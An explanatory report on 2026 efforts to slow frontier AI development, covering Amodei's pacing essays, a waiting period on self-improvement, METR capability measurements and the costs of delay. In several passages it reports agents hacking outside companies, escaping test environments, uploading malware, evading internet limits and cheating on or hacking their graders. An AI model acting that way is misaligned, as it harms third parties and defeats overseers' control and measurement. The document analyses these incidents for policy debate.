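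The first reply is convincing about a ban within one country, since democracies already take steps as large as closing one line of research. It is less convincing about the treaty, under which two governments would decide who may own advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. Whether the treaty is better than the alternative depends largely on how soon superintelligence could be built. If a company is likely to build it within a few years, a council of two governments that can each veto the other is probably safer than a handful of executives. If it is many decades away, other countries would be giving up a great deal of independence to prevent something that nobody was close to building.

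## Why did AI companies begin to ask for a slower pace in 2026?

At the start of 2026, the leading AI companies thought that none of them could slow down alone. On 26 January Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of AI in which he called the idea of stopping the technology untenable. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought its remedies more valuable than its warnings. Amodei wanted narrow rules that would gain time rather than halt progress, according to Quartz, and he opposed selling AI chips to China. A month later, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Semafor noted that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had both recently suggested that no company could slow down on its own without regulators' help.

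By the end of September, Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down, and Hassabis, Altman and Musk had backed him. OpenAI had also halted training twice. The change came mostly because AI systems were doing a fast-growing share of the work of building AI, and because some of them had broken out of their test environments and attacked real companies. Amodei had expected the first of these developments. He wrote in his January essay, in a passage Lockwood quotes, that AI might be only one or two years away from building its own successor.

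### How much of the work AI was doing

The Anthropic Institute, a research group within the company, tried to measure this in *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote it, reported that Anthropic's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, mostly because Claude was writing it. They warned that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. In March the company had polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they could produce about four times as much with AI as without it. Favaro and Clark thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

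AI companies had better evidence from a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster without breaking it. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster.

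Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents work on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in safety research. It measured how much they closed the gap between the weak model's result alone and the strong model's result when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

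Claude was less impressive at deciding what to try next. Favaro and Clark collected 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had made a poor choice, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whose choice was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 64%. These cases were easy to win because the researcher had gone wrong in all of them. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models suggested a better step only about 20% of the time.

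These are a company's figures about its own product, and Claude graded some of the tests. In November, the outside testing organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). That is well below the eightfold rise in code, but the speed at which models improve is a more important measure.

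In June, Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that alignment research and society could keep up, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that a pause would mean little unless several well-funded laboratories in more than one country stopped under the same conditions and each could check that the others had stopped. If a way to check existed and the other leading developers verifiably stopped or slowed, Anthropic expected to do so too.

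The offer required nothing of Anthropic until somebody built that system. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". The offer did not slow AI development, but it gave critics a public statement to hold the company to.

That same month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a whole day to say hello. He asked for the US government to have the power to block the release of dangerous models. This power would not depend on what other countries did, as a joint pause would.

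### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July, OpenAI's agents hacked into other companies. This alarmed people because nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, and OpenAI, a leading developer, had failed to contain them. Axios reported that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He had been one of the best-known advocates of faster AI development, but now said the industry might have to pace itself to give society time to prepare.

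On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked only that the US government support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development in case the world ever needs them. They did not ask for a slowdown to begin.

The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, when the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) described it. All of them worked at companies building frontier models. Fortune named Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. Amodei had not signed the 2023 pause letter, but this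 one was easier for him to sign because it committed his company to nothing and gave the first task to the government.

OpenAI also supported the letter as a company. In a statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Dean Ball had criticised the proposed ban on superintelligence but signed this letter. In a remark quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he explained that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". On Ball's reading, pacing would limit how much AI development speeds up, and people outside the industry might not notice a slowdown.

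Others wanted more. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), by a supporter who had missed the letter, argued that society was too fragile for so much change at once. It blamed the speed on competition between two companies that also had to pay off debts and justify their valuations.

### The September essay

Anthropic soon found incidents of its own. Over the summer it reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had got out onto the open internet. According to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training Again* (2026), the models reached real companies' servers and uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and two of the companies did not notice until Anthropic told them. Anthropic said that one of the models, Mythos 5, still believed it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was not.

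According to Fortune (2026), both companies blamed the training exercises in which their models learn by trial and error to earn a high score. Redwood Research, which examined OpenAI's agents, likewise concluded that they had been trying to earn a high score rather than following a long-term plan. If so, the same thing could happen at any company that trains agents this way.

Pressure from inside the companies also grew. Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had told an OpenAI all-staff meeting he was open to a voluntary pause that rival laboratories would join. Siddiqui linked this to the security disclosures, warnings from former researchers and resignations by employees. Jacob Coxon resigned that month. Resigning in protest means giving up a salary and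 often shares, so it is stronger evidence of concern than signing a letter.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that, if unchecked, AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

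Amodei's second reason was OpenAI's July incident. The agents had worked as a group, some of them sacrificing themselves for its success, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei thought that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He sees unreleased models, but he presented this as a worry rather than a calculation. It is easier to defend his more general point that the next such escape will do more harm if capabilities improve quickly and alignment does not.

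Amodei proposed three steps, which did not have to happen in strict order:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors, lasting access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government help.
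3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that the other side is complying.

Only the first step, embedding evaluators inside AI companies, was a commitment. Anthropic promised to take it on its own, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other companies. He borrowed the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. An ordinary auditor may see a finished model for a few weeks, but embedded evaluators would also see how a company trains its models, check whether it keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. Amodei put this step first because nobody can rely on a company's promise to slow down unless someone inside can confirm it. However, Rosenbacke and colleagues found that existing evaluators cannot stop anything, and embedded evaluators would have the same weakness.

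Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. But he now believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well.

Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the essay within hours. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Three days later, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

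The endorsements mattered because the companies' usual excuse for not slowing down was that their rivals would carry on. Four of the most powerful men in the industry had now publicly favoured a slower pace. They had not agreed on how much slower, who would measure it or what would happen to a company that did not slow down, and the second of Amodei's steps requires agreement on all three.

### A speed limit for self-improvement

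On 30 November, with Democrats about to take control of Congress, Amodei outlined a law. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can make it safe. He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe powerful AI could not be made safe, "we would stop".

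Under the law he proposed, companies at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. The government could block internal training runs as well as releases, whereas Amodei had requested only the power over releases in June. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.

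The law would also stop companies from training or using models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. In September Amodei had instead considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capability research. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh thinks the proposals together amount to something close to a licence to train.

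Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees with Dario Amodei about thresholds. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which had suggested capping capability research at 5% of a company's computing power. He supports giving the government power to block models, but thinks the science of risk assessment is still so poor that officials and companies will inevitably disagree over the results. A cap on computing power avoids that dispute, but it would hold back careful and careless companies equally.

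The most original part of the plan is a legal limit on the pace of recursive self-improvement. Amodei thought it would be dangerous for any company to let AI systems build their successors without human intervention or understanding, but he did not want to ban all use of AI in building AI, since companies have for years used it for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. To draw a line between the two, he proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

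Suppose a company finishes training such a model on 1 January and the wait is 60 days. Until 2 March, its researchers may not use the new model to write training code or run experiments for the next one. They can keep using the previous model, and they have two months to study the new one before it influences its successor. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait should matter more as AI development speeds up, because two months is a small part of a one-year development cycle but most of a ten-week one.

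Evaluators would need to know only which model the researchers were using, as with the AI Futures Project's nine-month wait. The hardest part is deciding which models count as "significantly" more capable. A company that releases many small improvements might argue that none of them meets that standard.

Anthropic promises that for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it "will not apply that model to research" meant to make future models more capable, according to a passage of Amodei's essay quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). It can still use the model for safety and security work. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

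Lifland calculates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

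Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development, so they are less independent than they look. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the 60-to-90-day wait would apply to every small improvement from January 2027. Even so, the estimated delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei had said would make a real difference. A delay that long would require an agency to extend the wait, or governments to combine it with other limits. The AI Futures Project's own nine-month wait is closer to the length needed.

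Olle Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its rivals do, was almost lost for words at the 14-day wait ("14 days!"). He had compared Amodei's September plan to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour instead of stopping. After reading the new essay, he changed 50 to 85. The comparison is fair to the 14-day wait but less fair to the proposed law, which would let the agency extend the wait and the government block a training run.

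On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, which supported limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Parekh says they would raise the limits only as safeguards are shown to work, but that they proposed no waiting period, enforcement or role for government. Their proposal depends on companies agreeing on the limits and keeping to them, while Amodei wants a law to guarantee that companies do both.

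### Does a slower pace suit the companies?

Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, which means bending rules to suit the companies they govern. These accusations became more serious in 2026 because Anthropic was about to sell its shares to the public. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, about ten weeks after the first pacing essay and eleven days before the second. An executive who warns that AI may soon be able to take over the internet is also telling investors that his product is extraordinarily powerful. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning the second essay was published.

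The timing is weak evidence, though. Shares move for many reasons, and Anthropic's had fallen below their offer price the week before. A company that wanted only to please its new shareholders would have little reason to postpone its next model. The Straits Times suggested that investors were pressing against a slowdown, since Anthropic had adopted a wait of 14 days when Amodei was recommending 60 to 90. If that is right, commercial pressure is a better explanation for the small size of the slowdown than for Amodei's decision to ask for one.

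A better version of the charge concerns competition. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can pay for licences, audits and security compliance more easily than a newcomer can. Amodei has also asked for measures that would hurt rivals directly. In the summer he called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which companies train models on the output of a stronger one, and he supports tighter controls on chips for China. He denied ever asking for a ban on models with public weights, which compete with Anthropic's. In June, Anthropic apologised for secretly limiting how customers could use its Fable 5 model for AI development and promised to make such limits visible (Willison, 2026). A hidden limit on that kind of work handicaps competitors, whatever its purpose.

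Other parts of Amodei's plan are harder to explain as self-interest. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. The waiting period starts when a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it would restrain the leading company first. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, although companies usually prefer one national rule to fifty state ones. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points, though he is a persistent critic of Anthropic.

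In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the charge that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position. He thinks Amodei feels obliged to describe what he expects. Outsiders can judge Amodei's proposals even though they cannot determine whether he is sincere, and a rule that helps Anthropic may still be a good one. It makes sense to look hardest at the proposals that burden Anthropic least and its rivals most, such as the limits on distillation and on Chinese chips.

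On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The center, which had also organised the 2023 statement on extinction, objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the company had dropped its promise to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included Max Tegmark and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They may agree that Anthropic's actions do not match its words without agreeing on what it should do instead.

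Amodei's answer is what he calls the "race to the top". He argues that a leading company can make others compete on safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works best for the company in front, and that staying in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to a safety standard he considers far too low.

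Competition for staff may well spread practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing risk reports, but a rival gains more by ignoring a slowdown than by copying it. Amodei's proposals reflect this, since he wants the law to require the longer wait and Anthropic has adopted only the shorter one on its own. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of hypocrisy about the wait, but it does not address the complaint that Anthropic is helping to create the danger it warns about.

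### What the companies have done to slow down

This section covers only OpenAI and Anthropic because endorsements by Musk and Hassabis are weak evidence of what SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind have done in their own labs.

| Company | When (2026) | Step |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July to August | Paused frontier training after its agents hacked other companies, and moved resources to safety |
| OpenAI | September | Stopped training and evaluating its newest models |
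| Anthropic | By late September | Moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, and stopped non-essential training |
| Anthropic | October | Agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices |
| Anthropic | November | Postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, adopted the 14-day wait, and held new frontier models back from general release |

OpenAI's first pause in training is less clear than its second. Altman said in July that the breach had forced the company to pause training. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported a pause in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, added that OpenAI was also slowing releases. All three were probably describing the same pause, since Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US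 government sites*, counted the September halt as the second in three months.

OpenAI halted training in September after an agent evaded the limits on its internet access during a test and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. According to Beijing Business Today, the company abandoned that training run and planned to start a new one with more work on alignment. It had also just disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services continued as normal. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future.

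This was a real stop, more drastic than any that Anthropic's old promise had produced. But it was a voluntary pause in Alaga and Schuett's sense, so OpenAI alone would decide when to resume. OpenAI also stopped taking new subscribers for its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro service in September, but that was because it was short of computing power.

Anthropic's steps have required some sacrifice. Amodei points out that a six-week delay is long because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says that no incident prompted the delay, that the company will extend it if security is not good enough by January, and that staff have used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. More than 100 additional technical employees, including several of the most senior, are moving from capability work to safety and security. Anthropic will not make new frontier models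 generally available until it has better filters against misuse.

Lifland estimates that the delay to training, seemingly the largest of these steps, will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would achieve more if Anthropic kept to it for every new model, but the company cannot show that it has done so until it next trains a model that advances the frontier.

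Most of this record comes from the companies' own announcements. The main exception is METR's access to Anthropic, and METR's November findings show that evaluators can publish results that make slowing down look more urgent. When the 14-day wait first applies, it will become clearer whether they can also confirm that a company has slowed down.

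## Would the extra time be useful, and worth what it costs?

When Amodei asked AI companies to slow down in September 2026, he also explained why he thought a pause had made little sense in 2023. He wrote that the question then was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were capable of little deception, cheating or hacking. He compared learning about alignment from them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 models did all of these things, so researchers could watch them go wrong and test remedies.

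The history of the field gives him some support. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that alignment research had already been through something like a pause. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose model to study, so they wrote theory, debated philosophy and ran toy experiments. Belrose thought little of the results and expected a halt at the level of GPT-4 to return researchers to that kind of work. In Belrose's view, they could already align GPT-4 "pretty well", so they had little left to learn from it.

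Belrose argued that researchers need real failures to learn from, and the models of 2026 provide them. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. Belrose's argument now supports spending longer on the models researchers already have.

But in 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for time for institutions as well as researchers, and governments can hire inspectors or work out how to count chips before any model can hack. Amodei is probably right that detailed rules written in 2023 would have aimed at the wrong dangers. Trained staff and ways of checking on companies would have stayed useful even if the rules changed, and his own proposals for 2027 depend on both. It is much less certain that governments would have used six months in 2023 to develop them.

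### What a year or two could buy

OpenAI and Anthropic both traced their 2026 security incidents to training exercises that reward a high score. To fix this, researchers have to redesign the exercises, train a model on the new ones, test whether it still cheats, and repeat the process if it does. A year is enough time for several rounds. Without a slowdown, a stronger model may replace the one they are studying before they finish the first round, as happened during Anthropic's long laboratory study of biological risk.

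The people who test models have the same trouble. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model's ability to complete long tasks, and by October 2026 it had published no such measurement for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. In May it began to warn that its results above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. For half a year, until METR published an update with longer tasks on 20 November, the best-known measure of AI progress could not reliably distinguish the strongest models.

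Legislators take longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. California's legislature passed SB 53 in about nine months, but it had debated a stricter bill the year before. One or two years is therefore enough for a law on a subject that legislators already know. A new agency, though, would have to recruit people who can evaluate a frontier model, and most of those people work for AI companies.

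### How far AI moves in a year

METR's time-horizon measure gives a rough idea of how much a delay would change. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. A 16-hour horizon means the agent should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person 16 hours. The agent itself usually works several times faster than a person.

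In METR's first data set, which covered 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months (METR 2026). Progress since 2023 has been faster. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October 2026, METR estimated the doubling time at 129 days, or a little over four months, with a range of 104 to 158 days.

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours today, or two working days, and the horizon doubles every four months. After a year, it will have doubled three times to 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. The table compares that with a six-month pause starting now, and with progress at half the speed.

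| Month | No slowdown | Six-month pause, then the old pace | Half the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 6 | 45 hours | 16 hours | 27 hours |
| 12 | 128 hours | 45 hours | 45 hours |
| 18 | 362 hours | 128 hours | 76 hours |
| 24 | 1,024 hours | 362 hours | 128 hours |

The pause delays the 128-hour model from month 12 to month 18, and halving the pace delays it to month 24. The two delays are equal after a year, but only the slower pace keeps adding to the delay after that. A pause gives researchers six months with one generation of models, which suits work on a known fault. Testers and lawmakers gain more from a slower pace because they have to keep up with each new generation.

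These figures are based on the generous assumptions that the pause stops all progress and that nobody catches up afterwards. They are also sensitive to the doubling time. With METR's range of 104 to 158 days, the horizon after a year without a slowdown could be between about 79 and 182 hours.

### How far to trust the measure

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimate of any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated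 AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she did not take the figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, since the true value could lie between 5.3 and 66 hours. Even so, by March she thought her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year was much too low.

Cheating makes the measurements even less reliable. R&D World reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, which is its normal rule. The horizon was more than 270 hours when METR counted the same attempts as successes, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, when it left them out. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

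Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length, so the finding complicates the history of the trend more than it complicates an example that starts at 16 hours.

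The most important limit is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. They come with clear instructions, and a computer can usually score the result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. He calculates that an extrapolation of METR's chart implied that, by September 2026, the best models would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate for its research work, about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough, because the 26.7 hours is reconstructed from other test scores and some of the requests at OpenAI may have been impossible. But even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, a gap of about 13 times remains.

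METR's November update supports the same conclusion. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI ability for one task, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

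This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that AI will soon run AI research without people, because research depends on choosing what to try. It is less reassuring about hacking, because a computer can check whether a break-in worked, and models have improved fastest on tasks that a computer can score.

### Computing power that piles up

AI development could be more dangerous after a pause than if it had continued steadily. This objection is known as the compute overhang, and Belrose's 2023 essay is its best-known statement. Most proposals would stop training but let companies keep making better chips. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, so it grows 16-fold in ten years. If a government then lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately use all the added computing power, and AI might improve in one leap. Belrose thought nearly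 all the risk of catastrophe came from such leaps, because people learn to control AI by correcting each system before they build a slightly stronger one.

AI computing power now accumulates far faster than that because companies are buying many more chips. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued through a two-year halt in training, and the total stock grew at the same rate, the world would end the halt with about 6.25 times as much AI computing power as it had at the start. A developer using the same share of it could then begin a training run about six times as large as its last.

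Better methods would add to this if research on small models continued. MIRI assumes that they cut the computing power needed by two-thirds each year, which is a ninefold saving over two years. Combined with the gain from chips, that is equivalent to a 56-fold increase in training compute. The increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about seventyfold and took almost three years.

Sales would probably not keep growing at that rate, because companies buy many of these chips to train new models. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, makes a related point in an exchange under *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*. He accepts that a pause is meant to gain time to improve the situation, but doubts that the industry's present finances and companies would survive one. If he is right, a pause would do serious economic damage, and different companies might lead when it ends. But far fewer chips would accumulate, so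 a critic who predicts this damage has a weaker case for objecting that chips would pile up.

Regulators could also raise the limit in steps, for example by letting the largest training run double every six months until it caught up with the available chips. Belrose replies that capability would still rise faster than it would have without a pause, and that politicians are unlikely to manage a careful schedule. If training runs grew at half their usual rate for two years while chips grew at the full rate, the unused margin would be 2.5-fold, compared with 6.25-fold after a full pause. MIRI's draft treaty avoids most of the problem by limiting chips and research as well, but it would require much more intrusive enforcement.

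Even if AI caught up completely after a pause, it would only reach roughly the level it would have reached anyway, and people would have had two more years to prepare. That is a good trade only if what they learn from today's models still works on models trained with fifty times as much effective compute. The overhang is therefore a strong argument against ending a long pause on a fixed date. It is a weak argument against a six-month pause, because at Epoch AI's rate the supply of chips would grow by only about 60% in that time.

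### The people who die while others wait

Amodei supports a slower pace but also gives one of the best reasons against it. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, mainly argue on moral grounds that delay will let people die. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book helped to alarm Musk, now makes a more careful version of the case. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that about 170,000 people die every day. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that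 one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He thinks building superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having a risky operation for severe heart disease.

Delay would also cost money, which matters most to the poor. If AI raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, a year's delay would leave people about 7% poorer than they would otherwise have been, for as long as the boom lasted.

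Andreessen's charge of murder also applies to people who rush a system that kills everyone, because they too would have caused preventable deaths. How much harm a slowdown does also depends on what it stops. Doctors and chemists could keep using existing models during a halt in frontier training, and MIRI's draft would allow exceptions for medical AI. New treatments also need long clinical trials, as Bostrom concedes, so few people would die in the first year because of the delay. But the delay would push back every later cure by the same amount, and people would die waiting for those cures.

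### Resilience instead of delay

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise, shared by accelerationists and campaigners for a ban, that AI will soon transform everything. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that after a method is invented, companies have to build products around it and people have to change how they work, which takes decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, society already has most of the time that a pause is supposed to provide.

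They therefore want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents, whoever causes them. For example, defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, and laboratories that sell DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. They think restricting who may build AI would make society more fragile, because it would leave the technology in a few hands and fewer people would learn to defend against it.

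Naam's figures and METR's tests of judgement are both consistent with their view. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Slow adoption offers less protection against a developer losing control of its own model during a test, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

Resilience and delay also depend on each other more than the essay acknowledges. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, the delay made the software repairs useful, since attackers with the same model would otherwise have started on the same day as the defenders.

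### How much risk is growth worth?

Some economists and philosophers have tried to weigh these costs against the danger of extinction. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, published a simple model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g*, but each year it also has a constant chance *δ* of killing everyone. A planner decides how many years, *T*, to run it before switching it off for good. If *c*<sub>0</sub> is consumption today and *u* is the well-being that people get from consumption, the planner wants to make this as large as possible:

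*e*<sup>−*δT*</sup> × *u*(*c*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*gT*</sup>)

The first term is the chance that humanity survives *T* years of AI, and the second is how well off the survivors are. The planner should stop when

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* / *δ*

where *u*′(*c*) is the well-being that one more unit of consumption adds. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today. It rises as people get richer, because they gain less from additional goods and have more to lose by dying.

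With growth of 10% a year and an annual extinction risk of 1%, the right side (growth divided by risk) is 10. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, a common assumption, the planner runs AI for 40 years. In that time consumption grows 55-fold, and there is a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If extra consumption loses its value faster (2 instead of 1 on economists' usual scale), the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. At an annual risk of 2%, the right side falls to 5, below the left side's starting value of 6, and the planner never switches AI on.

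A small change in an assumption about people's preferences moves the acceptable risk from 4% to 33%. Bostrom notes another result, that people should tolerate far more risk if AI also lowers death rates, because they would then be risking their lives for longer lives as well as more goods. But Jones's basic model cannot show whether a pause is worthwhile, because its yearly risk stays the same however long people wait.

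### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

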